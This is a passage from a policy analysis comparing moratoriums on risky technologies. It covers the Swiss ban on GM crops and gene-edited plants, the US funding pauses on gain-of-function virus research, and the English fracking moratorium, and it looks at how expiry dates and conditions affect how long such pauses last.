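| March 2010 | 27 November 2013 | Await NFP 59 and prepare rules for growing GM and other crops side by side |
| March 2013 | 27 November 2017 | Public opposition, and GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
| June 2017 | 31 December 2021 | The same |
| March 2022 | 31 December 2025 | Study the legal questions raised by gene editing and watch what the EU does |
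| June 2025 | 31 December 2030 | Give parliament time to pass rules on gene editing |

Isliker and colleagues come close to saying that parliament kept finding new excuses for the moratorium. They doubt that it is still proportionate, and they suspect that the government is now protecting economic interests rather than health or nature, which would be harder to reconcile with the constitutional freedom to do business. The United States and Canada also objected at the World Trade Organization that the 2022 extension was protectionist.

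The charge is only partly fair. NFP 59 finished its research before biologists showed, in 2012, that they could use the CRISPR system to cut DNA at a chosen place. Gene editing with CRISPR can change a plant without adding genes from another species, often in ways that no test can distinguish from a natural mutation. This raised a new question for the government, which argued in 2021 that there was too little data to answer it. But no research on risk could have removed the reasons given in 2013 and 2017, because even a perfect safety record would not show that shoppers wanted GM food or that farmers would gain by giving up their GM-free label. If the voters of 2005 thought the research programme was a test that would end the moratorium, they misunderstood it.

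Parliament also failed to make the rules that were supposed to replace the moratorium. In 2013 it told the government to prepare rules for growing GM crops alongside other crops. The government proposed them in 2016, along with special zones for GM farming. Parliament clearly rejected the proposal, extended the moratorium and deleted the instruction.

Something similar happened with gene editing. When parliament extended the moratorium in 2022, it ordered the government to present a bill on gene-edited plants by mid-2024, which would have left about 18 months to debate it before the moratorium ended. The lower house's science committee, the Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, describes the delays in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024). The government first moved the date to mid-2025 to study the EU's plans. It then decided to write a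 separate law and moved the date to early 2026, after the moratorium's end.

The parliamentary committee proposed extending the moratorium by two years. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the government argued for five and that the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42. The government had once advised voters to reject the moratorium, but now wanted it extended because it feared a legal vacuum, according to Swissinfo. If the moratorium had lapsed, gene-edited plants would still have needed approval under the Gene Technology Act, but Switzerland had no detailed rules for growing them next to other crops, partly because parliament had refused to make any.

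The Swiss moratorium caused little economic disruption, which probably explains much of the support for extending it. The science committee found that it had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy. Imports of approved GM food and feed remained legal, and few farmers were asking for GM seed. In the consultation of 2020 and 2021, all 25 cantons that replied supported an extension, as did 80 percent of the 116 respondents. The opponents were mostly business groups and some expert bodies, including the biosafety commission. Several research organisations took no position, saying that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

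### Gene editing and the Swiss position in 2026

Waiting now has greater drawbacks because of a change in EU law. In June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for gene-edited plants, as the plant breeder Bruno Studer describes in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026). The rules distinguish plants whose changes could also have come about naturally or through conventional breeding (NGT1) from more heavily modified ones (NGT2). Under the compromise that the Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei's *Die Schweiz kann anders!* (2026) described shortly before the final vote, an NGT1 plant can have up to 20 changes and needs no risk assessment, and only its seed needs a label.

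Switzerland gets much of its seed from the EU and will struggle to tell which imported varieties have been gene-edited. In April 2025, the government published a draft law that would exempt gene-edited plants without foreign genes from the moratorium and make them easier to approve. The industry association scienceindustries (2026) calls the draft unworkable. The biosafety commission (EFBS) also feared that it would make nothing easier in practice, and wanted Switzerland to align with the EU.

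The Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, which campaigns against GM crops, argues instead that regulators should keep assessing each plant, because CRISPR can produce combinations of genes that conventional breeding could hardly produce. It also points out that farmers worldwide were growing only three gene-edited crops for the market, two kinds of maize and a Japanese tomato. That weakens the case for hurrying, although the rules themselves may be one reason the number is so low.

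Opponents of GM food tried to settle the question with a popular initiative for stricter rules, which needed 100,000 signatures. World Radio Switzerland reported that they said they had collected 137,000, but the Federal Chancellery counted just over 98,000, of which about 96,400 were probably valid. The initiative failed, and Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* reports that its organisers asked prosecutors to investigate the missing signatures. So the moratorium continues until the end of 2030, with no agreement on what should follow it.

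### How an expiry date moves the burden

An expiry date moves the burden of finding a majority from those who want to end a rule to those who want to keep it. Suppose a parliament has 100 members and needs 51 votes to change the law. Of those members, 45 want to keep a rule, 40 want to end it, and 15 will not vote for either side. If the rule is permanent, it stays because its opponents cannot repeal it, but if it expires this year, it ends because its supporters cannot renew it.

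This matters most where many people can block a bill. The United States is an extreme case, because a bill normally has to pass two chambers and get the president's signature, and a minority of senators can often hold it up. It matters much less where one side has a secure majority, as in Switzerland. Supporters of the moratorium there had to win a vote every few years, but they won the last one in the lower house by more than three to one. Supporters in New Zealand also had to get an extension passed, and they could not.

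In "Temporary Legislation" (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that an expiry date makes a law easier to pass but harder to keep. Opponents have less reason to fight a law that will end by itself, but its supporters must get it passed again to keep it. He thought temporary laws suited newly recognised risks, because legislators who know little now can act at once and decide again when they know more. This assumes that they will look at the new information when the law comes up for renewal.

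Swiss votes provide some evidence that temporary rules are easier to pass. In 1998 voters rejected by about two to one an initiative that would have permanently banned releasing GM organisms. In 2005 they approved the five-year moratorium. The comparison is imperfect because the 1998 initiative also covered GM animals and patents, which alarmed medical researchers and the drug industry. But voters unsure about GM crops could more easily accept a pause than a ban.

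### Do temporary rules become permanent?

The federal ban on assault weapons, semi-automatic guns that Congress defined largely by their military-style features, passed the House of Representatives in May 1994 by 216 votes to 214, and the final law set it to expire after ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun makers' allies then turned against their own bill, which failed by 90 votes to 8. President George W. Bush had promised to sign a renewal, but the House never voted on one, and the ban expired in September 2004. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed to repeal it, and the March vote suggests that they would have lost in the Senate.

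Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act had the opposite outcome. It required states and counties with a history of racial discrimination in voting to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress passed it in 1965 for five years, then renewed it in 1970 for five years, in 1975 for seven, and in 1982 and 2006 for 25 each. The Senate passed the 2006 renewal by 98 votes to none, but Congress kept a formula for choosing which places the rule covered that relied on data from elections between 1964 and 1972. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula because it no longer reflected current conditions, and the approval requirement stopped working 18 years before its expiry date.

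The Swiss extensions show the same weakness. An expiry date can force another vote on a pause, but it can't make legislators rethink the pause. For the latest extension, the science committee skipped the usual public consultation because everyone's position was known and it expected to learn nothing new.

Individual laws are poor evidence of how often temporary rules survive, because people remember the striking ones. The best counts come from American states, which began putting expiry dates on their own agencies in 1976. An agency would then close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it. About three dozen states had adopted such dates within five years. In 1982 Common Cause, a citizens' group that had promoted the idea, surveyed the results for roughly 1,500 agencies. The states had ended about one in five, changed nearly a third and left somewhat fewer than half unchanged.

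Most of the agencies survived, which fits the saying about temporary measures, but one in five is a lot given how rarely governments close anything. The figure needs some caution because many of the agencies were small licensing boards that few people would miss, and Common Cause had an interest in the scheme's success. Legislators also grew tired of the work. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states again, about a dozen had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

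The claim that temporary rules become permanent is therefore too strong. A temporary rule seems likely to survive if it has a steady majority and places little burden on its supporters, as in Switzerland, but such a rule would probably survive without an expiry date too. Expiry dates have the most effect on rules whose support has narrowed or whose supporters are no longer in government.

### Ending on a date or on a condition

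A big advantage of an expiry date over a condition is that nobody has to judge whether it has been met. New Zealand's pause was set to end on 29 October 2003, which left no room for the kind of argument Swedish ministers could have for months about whether a rock formation was good enough. A fixed date also lets companies plan and gives officials a deadline for their work.

The weakness of an expiry date is that it doesn't depend on whether the safeguards are ready. New Zealand's new rules arrived just in time, but a longer argument in parliament could easily have delayed them past the end of the pause. The expiring limits in the Iran nuclear agreement raised the same worry. A condition avoids this problem because the pause lasts until the safeguards are ready. But the pause can then last indefinitely, as in California, and someone has to decide when the safeguards are ready.

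In practice, Switzerland's moratorium combined the drawbacks of an expiry date and a condition. The law contained only a date, so opponents of the moratorium had no condition they could meet and then hold parliament to. But politicians treated the date as if it depended on finishing first the research and later the new rules, and postponed it whenever that work was late. Parliament set the tasks, judged the results and could drop a task it no longer liked, as it did in 2017.

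A legislator could instead write both an end date and a safeguard condition into the law. The pause might end on a fixed date if an independent body had certified the safeguards by then, and otherwise continue for one year at a time, with a public explanation of what was missing. Legislators would still have to decide how to choose the body and define the safeguards, but the pause would no longer expire before the safeguards were ready, and it would be harder to prolong once they were.

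It also matters which rule has the expiry date. When a restriction expires, work goes ahead by default, so delay and deadlock favour the technology. They have the opposite effect when a permission expires, because work then stops unless the permission is renewed. The Swiss Gene Technology Act also puts an expiry date on permissions. As Isliker and colleagues note, an approval to market a GM organism lasts at most ten years. A company that wants to keep selling its seed must then make the case for it again, and the authorities must consider any new evidence before they grant another approval.

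## United States pauses on funding for risky virus research

The United States has twice held up research on dangerous viruses, whereas Switzerland and New Zealand let experiments with GM crops continue and made only farmers wait. In October 2014 the federal government stopped new funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more harmful. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had adopted a review procedure. In May 2025 it ordered a broader suspension, again to last until a new policy was ready. That policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late, and the suspended projects were still on hold in September.

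Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is uncontroversial, but people disagree about the small part that could make a pathogen spread more easily among people or make them sicker. Supporters of this work hope to learn which natural changes in a virus would signal a coming pandemic, while critics fear that an altered virus will escape and start one.

### What set off the 2014 pause

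In 2011, scientists revealed that they had made forms of a deadly bird flu that spread easily among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In early 2012, virologists agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The voluntary halt lasted more than a year, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017).

The federal pause on funding for risky virus research followed laboratory accidents unrelated to that research. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they mistakenly believed they had killed. In July, researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government cold room. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes both incidents in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). In a November 2014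 FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) gave that year's laboratory accidents as its reason for reassessing the research.

The U.S. Government (2014) announced on 17 October that agencies would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. Scientists could still study natural strains unless they expected the work to have the same effects. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

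The pause was less strict for work that was already funded. The government stopped experiments under existing contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause.

The pause covered few projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, first identified 18 and eventually counted 21. Its infectious disease institute alone had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year, as Shea (2014) told Congress in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. NIH later exempted 10 of the 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* quotes NIH's director, Francis Collins, as calling the remaining 11 "probably obsolete" by the end of the pause. Nearly half of the projects qualified for an exception meant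 for urgent needs, which suggests that either the original scope was too wide or officials interpreted "urgently necessary" broadly.

The pause covered only federal funding because it was an executive branch decision about its own spending, which needed no new law. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, had little power over privately funded laboratories unless they handled pathogens on a special list. White House officials told GAO they had believed federal money supported most research of this kind, but they could not say how much private funders supported.

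### From a one-year plan to a three-year pause

The government allowed six months for expert advice and three more to write a policy. The whole process took 38 months.

The advice came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee. It commissioned a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages and a paper on ethics, and discussed the issues at two National Academies symposia. In 2016 it concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It recommended that experts from several fields review such projects before anyone funded them. It also wanted the government to consider ways to oversee these projects regardless of who funded them.

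The Obama White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS turned it into a framework that December, known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". NIH lifted the pause the same day HHS issued the framework.

Under P3CO, an agency considering a proposal for funding had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it referred the proposal to a review group at HHS. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the potential benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work equally well, and whether the laboratory could cope with an accident. It then made a recommendation, which the funding agency could reject.

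Collins said the framework was not a particularly significant change, since NIH had been assessing and funding some of these experiments throughout the pause. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for tighter rules, called it "a small step forward" in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. He thought the criterion about safer methods was flawed. Only the dangerous experiment can show whether a particular natural strain could evolve to spread among ferrets, so scientists who ask that question will always meet the criterion. Yet he thought the answer would be of little use because every natural strain is different. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, would have liked to see the framework working before the government ended the pause.

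### Four referrals in almost eight years

By September 2022 the review group had considered three proposals. The group approved two of them in 2018, both bird flu projects that NIH had funded in 2013 and then paused. It found the third acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. By July 2025 the group had considered four proposals, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers had changed or cut parts of three of the projects, and the fourth received no funding.

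A number this low could mean that NIH was failing to refer projects. The review group could examine only the projects that a funding agency sent it, and nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". An expert told GAO that the phrase could mean "more likely than not", but that other people might read it as "certain". Officials at HHS and the CDC agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, although NIH's infectious disease institute had instructed its staff, in its own written guidance, to refer doubtful cases.

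One grant that the group never reviewed became especially controversial. It funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. NIH decided that the work was outside P3CO because nobody had shown that these viruses infected humans, and because it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. That may be a fair reading of the framework, but it meant that NIH's own forecast determined whether anyone outside NIH would check it.

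The low number could also be a sign that the system was working. The advisory board had wanted to catch only a small subset of research. Scientists could also avoid review by switching to safer experiments, which would leave fewer dangerous ones to review. NIH's infectious disease institute let them remove the work that required review or submit a new proposal.

Four referrals are consistent with either explanation. The number of proposals NIH had considered referring, and its reasons for not referring the rest, would help distinguish the two, but this information was not public. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and explain its reviews more openly, but HHS had done neither by December 2025.

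### The 2024 policy and the order of May 2025

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that combined P3CO with the rules on dual-use research, which is legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. The policy divided the research into two categories, and U.S. Government guidance provided for department-level review of the category that included enhanced pandemic pathogens. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

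On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for the government to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. COVID-19 had already made the subject far more political. None of the literature GAO reviewed definitively tied an outbreak to such research, but one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that the research had caused the pandemic.

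NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until August, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026.

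This policy applies to any biological agent and names seven outcomes of concern, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks such an outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of producing it, if the research could cause serious harm to society. If the outcome is merely possible, a new central body must first review the project to confirm that the ban does not apply.

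For the banned research, the commitment is no longer conditional. A laboratory cannot qualify by improving its ventilation or training, because the required mitigation plan must ensure that the dangerous research does not happen. Agencies can request a faster review in an emergency, but this differs from the exemptions granted to 10 projects after 2014.

The suspension is still conditional and continues until agencies have issued guidance on the new rules and the review mechanisms exist. The central body was due to be set up by 18 October 2026 and guidance to research institutions was due by 17 November, but it is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the flagged research as paused. Another passage of the July policy gives departments 180 days for their guidance instead of 120, so the suspension could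 run into January 2027 without clearly breaching the policy.

### Did vague rules stop useful work?

Many virologists think the pause held back useful research. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported at the time that the 2014 announcement left researchers unsure how to proceed. Shea noted a concern that a loosely worded ban could reach work on seasonal flu vaccines. Ron Fouchier, whose ferret experiments had helped start the dispute, had projects that were approved but on hold for years. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board and did not oppose oversight, was speaking for himself when he said he feared the moratorium had delayed vital research.

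The complaint is stronger against the newer rules. Critics point out that NIH halted studies of tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Scientists must now predict in writing whether their work could produce one of the seven outcomes. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous research, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so a cautious scientist might well choose another subject. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

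Biosecurity specialists who favour restrictions reply that the lost benefits are small compared with the harm of a pandemic. Lipsitch argued in 2017 that experiments with enhanced viruses had done almost nothing to improve preparedness, while human error kept causing laboratory accidents. Experts disagree about the benefits. Of the eight GAO interviewed, seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four said it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

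Broad wording also has a reasonable defence, because precise lists leave gaps. In 2021 the CDC added certain hybrids of the original SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus to its list of controlled pathogens. The next year, researchers at Boston University described a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains, which the list did not cover. A rule based on outcomes can cover a virus that nobody has thought to list, but someone has to predict the outcome.

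This defence does not show that the 2025 suspension covered the right projects. Some of the tuberculosis projects may have involved drug resistance, which would be a reason to look at them closely, but tuberculosis, the subject of half the halted projects, was not what most people feared when they called for a pause. Lipsitch, who still favours stricter regulation, warned in an article republished by Huxiu that the new policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The virologists' case seems weaker when applied to the 2014 pause, which affected 21 projects, almost half of which were allowed to resume.

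### A condition that officials could meet on paper

Accidents in government laboratories prompted the 2014 pause, but the government could end it by adopting a policy, without making any laboratory safer. Even a weak policy would have met this condition. Nobody had to show that the review procedure worked, and Inglesby objected to this.

A condition based on safety would have been much harder to write. Officials would have had to set an acceptable probability of an experiment starting a pandemic and find a way to measure it, and experts disagreed widely about the size of the risk. Sweden's "absolutely safe" requirement showed what can happen to a standard that is impossible to meet. As a middle course, the government could have kept the pause until the review group had handled several proposals and published its reasoning, or until inspectors had confirmed that the failures of 2014 were fixed.

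The choice of condition also affected how long the pauses lasted. Unlike the Swedish reactor owners, virologists could do nothing to meet the condition, because only the government could finish the document. Officials lost little by being late, and work stayed stopped until they finished. A planned year became more than three, and in 2025 and 2026, 120 days became more than 14 months. The pauses probably held up better than the Swedish condition because the government gave up very little by keeping its promise.

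NIH and the other funders also judged the research they wanted to support. In 2014 they decided which experiments the pause covered and which deserved exceptions. Under P3CO they decided which projects to refer to the review group and whether to follow its advice. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council believed only the funding agency had the authority to award the money. There is no sign that NIH ignored the review group, and the conditions it attached to the two bird flu projects it funded matched the group's recommendations. The process was weaker at the earlier step, when NIH chose which projects the group would review.

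The 2026 policy partly addresses this problem. It requires every applicant to state in writing whether the project could be dangerous gain-of-function research, and the central body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. But the funding agencies set up this body, and its verdict is still only a recommendation to them. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would instead have created an independent board with the power to approve or refuse funding.

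All these rules rest on executive decisions, which a later president can reverse. Trump ordered the replacement of the 2024 policy one day before it was due to take effect, much as he had revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI. The July 2026 policy replaced rules from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The most recent changes to the virus research rules have made them stricter, so a commitment that is easy to rewrite does not always get weaker, but it does become harder to rely on. Universities that spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy have some reason to wait before they spend much on the next one.

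Only Congress could make the restrictions more durable and extend them to everyone. In the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would require a law. Universities with federal life sciences funding must now report this research each year, even if someone else pays for it. The government encourages but does not require laboratories that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get federal funding later.

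## Fracking in England: earthquake limits and an energy crisis

In November 2019 the British government stopped fracking in England until someone produced compelling new evidence about the earthquakes it causes. In September 2022, during an energy crisis, a new prime minister lifted the moratorium without that evidence. Her successor restored it five weeks later, before any company had fracked a well. No legislature had to approve any of these decisions, as with the American pauses on virus research.

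Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas. The fluid can also reach a fault, an existing break in the rock, and make it slip, which causes a usually tiny earthquake.

### A limit of magnitude 0.5

In spring 2011 the company Cuadrilla set off tremors of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5 while fracking Britain's first shale gas well, near Blackpool in Lancashire. The government halted fracking for about a year and in 2012 introduced a traffic-light rule. An operator could keep injecting fluid while tremors stayed below magnitude 0 and had to proceed with caution between 0 and 0.5. If a tremor reached 0.5, the operator had to stop injecting for at least 18 hours.

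Each whole step on the magnitude scale means ten times as much ground movement and about 32 times as much energy. People seldom notice tremors weaker than about magnitude 1.5, so a tremor of 0.5 is harmless in itself. Regulators treated it as a warning that fluid might have reached a fault that could slip further. Cuadrilla's consultants had proposed a limit of 1.7, but independent experts advising the government preferred 0.5 because it left a wider safety margin.

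The rule was itself a small conditional commitment. Its trigger was unusually clear because it was a seismometer reading, which neither the company nor a minister had to interpret.

Cuadrilla began fracking at Preston New Road, also near Blackpool, in October 2018. By mid-December seismologists had recorded 57 tremors, the largest of magnitude 1.5, and the company had repeatedly stopped work. It said it had fracked only two of the well's 41 sections as planned. Cuadrilla and its supporters argued that nobody could produce gas commercially under such a limit, and pointed out that regulators in parts of western Canada let operators continue up to magnitude 4. Dozens of geoscientists publicly asked the government to review the rule.

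The argument had some merit. Baptie, Segou and colleagues (2022) later reviewed the research for the government in *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing*. They cited research recommending a gap between the amber and red limits wide enough for operators to change what they are doing. England's gap was half a unit of magnitude. They also suggested that regulators could consider the same risk targets for every energy industry that can cause earthquakes.

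Cuadrilla started work on a second well on 15 August 2019, and a magnitude 1.55 tremor interrupted it six days later, according to Power Technology. More than 100 tremors followed that month. One reached magnitude 2.9 on 26 August, almost three days after Cuadrilla had last injected fluid. DrillOrDrop's *Fracking review sent to ministers* (2022) calls it the largest earthquake that fracking has caused in the UK. It moved the ground about 250 times as much as a tremor at the limit would, and residents reported damage to their homes.

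This was a problem for both sides. The strict limit had not prevented the earthquake, because a fault can still slip after pumping stops. A limit of 1.7 would have allowed more injection and might not have prevented it either.

### The moratorium and its condition

The Oil and Gas Authority, the industry's regulator, suspended work at the site. It then reported that nobody could use current technology to accurately predict the probability or size of tremors from fracking. On 2 November 2019 ministers announced a moratorium "until compelling new evidence is provided" (UK Government, *Government ends support for fracking*). A written statement two days later specified that the evidence must address how to predict and manage the tremors (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2019).

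The Infrastructure Act 2015 required any company that wanted to frack for shale gas to get consent from the energy secretary. Ministers imposed the moratorium by announcing a "presumption" against granting further consents, without amending the act. They added that the energy secretary would still consider each application on its merits, in accordance with the law. English courts generally do not let a minister with a discretionary power decide in advance never to use it. The moratorium was therefore a statement of how ministers intended to use a power they still had.

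The regulator was a partial second check. It said it was unlikely to approve any company's fracking plan without new evidence, but it too was describing how it expected to use its judgement.

The condition was also vague. DrillOrDrop (2019), a news site covering onshore oil and gas, reported that people were already asking what would count as compelling evidence. With a general election six weeks away, some also suspected an electoral tactic, since polling for a Conservative environmental group had suggested that support for fracking could lose the party marginal seats. In their election manifesto, the Conservatives promised not to support fracking "unless the science shows categorically that it can be done safely". Read literally, this was about as demanding as Sweden's "absolutely safe".

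Companies could not easily meet the condition on their own, because the most direct evidence about how English shale behaves comes from fracking it, which the moratorium prevented. They could still survey the rock, improve their models and study wells abroad, but it was unclear how far this would satisfy a minister.

### What the 2022 review found

Gas prices rose through 2021 and soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In April, Kwasi Kwarteng, then business and energy secretary, asked the British Geological Survey to review the science. Kwarteng (2022) wrote in his commissioning letter that the reasons for the pause had "not gone away" and that the government had found no compelling new evidence so far. He acknowledged that shale gas would not solve the immediate problem of high prices, but thought the invasion justified keeping every source of energy under consideration.

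He gave the survey three months and ruled out new test wells or monitoring, so its scientists could only assess existing research. They delivered the review in early July.

Baptie and colleagues found that machine learning could now pick out small earthquakes that older methods missed, and so reveal hidden faults. Statistical forecasts also showed promise when they included data on the injection. Yet forecasting large earthquakes and their size remained "a scientific challenge". Methods for estimating the largest likely tremor did not account for tremors that come after pumping stops, like the one in August 2019, or for faults that extend beyond the fracked rock. Before work began, geologists could not find every fault capable of an earthquake of up to magnitude 3, even with the best available data.

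Kwarteng had asked whether companies might find safer rock outside Lancashire. There was too little exploration data from elsewhere to answer with much confidence. In North America, about 1 percent of fracked wells could be linked to earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, but the figure was above 30 percent in some areas, so experience there did not settle the question either.

### Was the condition met, and did it matter legally?

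Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022 and announced two days later that she would end the moratorium. The business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, formally lifted it on 22 September, the day the government published the review.

The condition had not been met. Kwarteng had said in April that the evidence was missing, and the scientists he commissioned did not provide it. DrillOrDrop's *Significant knowledge gaps makes forecasting fracking earthquakes a scientific challenge* (2022) reported that their findings did not appear to justify the decision. Rees-Mogg mostly argued for accepting more risk. In a statement quoted in DrillOrDrop's *Government says people living near fracking sites should tolerate more risk* (2022), he said it was in the national interest for people near the sites to "tolerate a higher degree of risk and disturbance". Argus Media's *England fracking ban lifted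 to boost UK energy supply* reported that he also told the BBC the 0.5 limit was "too low".

The industry's trade body, UKOOG (2022), had a better argument. It pointed out that the review called for more data from the UK, and it offered to collect them. If only fracking can produce that evidence, a moratorium on all fracking could last forever. This is a reason to rewrite the condition, perhaps to allow a few closely monitored test wells, but it does not show that anyone had met the condition.

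The unmet condition made little legal difference. The moratorium was set out in a written statement, not an act of parliament, so Rees-Mogg could replace it with a new statement without a vote. Opponents could have gone to court, but they would have had to show that he had acted irrationally or unlawfully, which is much harder than showing that the evidence was weak.

Companies still needed consent for each project, along with planning permission, environmental permits and the regulator's approval. Ministers were also considering changes to the planning process. IEMA's *Government lifts fracking ban and considers bypassing local planning* (2022) describes a proposal to classify fracking sites as nationally important infrastructure, which would have taken planning decisions away from local councils.

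A crisis makes delay more harmful, but it is doubtful how much this one did. A new fracking industry would have needed years to produce much gas, and would have sold it at prices set largely by the European market. Truss could reasonably argue that Britain would want its own supply in the 2030s, but that was also true before the invasion and gave her no reason to act within weeks. The moratorium was politically hard to keep in September 2022 mainly because the government was under pressure over energy bills and wanted to show that it was doing something.

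### The October vote and the restoration

On 19 October the opposition Labour Party forced a vote on a motion that called for a fracking ban and would have set aside time on 29 November for a bill to impose it. The motion, recorded in the House of Commons' *Ban on Fracking for Shale Gas Bill* (2022), lost by roughly 90 votes.

The result is weak evidence of how many MPs wanted fracking, because the motion would have given the opposition control of the parliamentary timetable and Conservative party managers had called the vote a test of confidence in the government. During the debate, a minister told MPs that it was not a confidence vote. More than 30 Conservatives did not vote, though some had permission to be away, and there were accusations that colleagues had been manhandled into the voting lobby. Truss, whose economic plans had already collapsed, resigned the next day.

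Rishi Sunak took office on 25 October and told parliament the next day that he stood by the manifesto. On 27 October the new business secretary, Grant Shapps, restored the presumption against consents (Shapps 2022). He used almost the same words as the government had in 2019, including the condition about compelling new evidence, and cited the geological review that Rees-Mogg had published alongside the opposite decision.

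Sunak and Shapps both gave the manifesto as the reason for restoring the moratorium. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Truss had been elected on the same manifesto and dropped the promise anyway. Sunak had also said during that summer's leadership contest that he would support fracking where local people agreed to it. The manifesto probably mattered because it gave Conservative opponents of fracking a specific promise to hold their leaders to, and let Sunak reverse the policy without seeming to give in to Labour.

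Local opposition is also a well-supported explanation. Mark Menzies, the Conservative MP whose constituency included Preston New Road, challenged Rees-Mogg in parliament on the day the moratorium ended. Truss had promised that fracking would happen only with local consent, but her ministers never settled how a community would give it. Cuadrilla seems to have recognised the problem, since it offered residents a share of the revenue in *UK Government lifts moratorium on hydraulic fracturing in England* (2022). This shows that restoring the moratorium was popular with the MPs Sunak needed, but not that their support decided the matter for him.

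Weak investor interest explains less of what happened. ECIU's *Fracking for energy security in the UK* notes that nobody had proved that Britain had shale gas worth extracting, and Cuadrilla's founder, who had left the company, doubted that investors would take the risk. This helps to explain why no company rushed to drill and why stopping them did Sunak so little harm. But the companies that were interested objected strongly. In Cuadrilla's *UK Government reimposes moratorium on hydraulic fracturing in England* (2022), its chief executive, Francis Egan, said that it "beggars belief" to reimpose the moratorium in an energy crisis.

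Falling gas prices may also have helped. Gas for delivery the next month fell from a record 598 pence per therm on 26 August to about 185 on 25 October (S&P Global, 2022). But that was still several times the pre-crisis price, and Shapps's stated reasons were the state of the science and the manifesto.

The moratorium probably returned mainly because the prime minister changed, which had little to do with fracking. If Truss's economic plans had gone better, it might well have stayed lifted. Reinstating it was also easier because five weeks had been too short for anyone to get the necessary approvals, so Sunak had no working wells to close and no investors in new ones to compensate. Sweden's government could not have reversed its decision as cheaply once the reactors were running.

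### From moratorium to ban

Labour won the 2024 election after promising to ban fracking permanently. By late 2026 the moratorium was still ministerial policy. The UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) was introduced on 4 November and reached its second reading, the first main debate on a bill, in early December.

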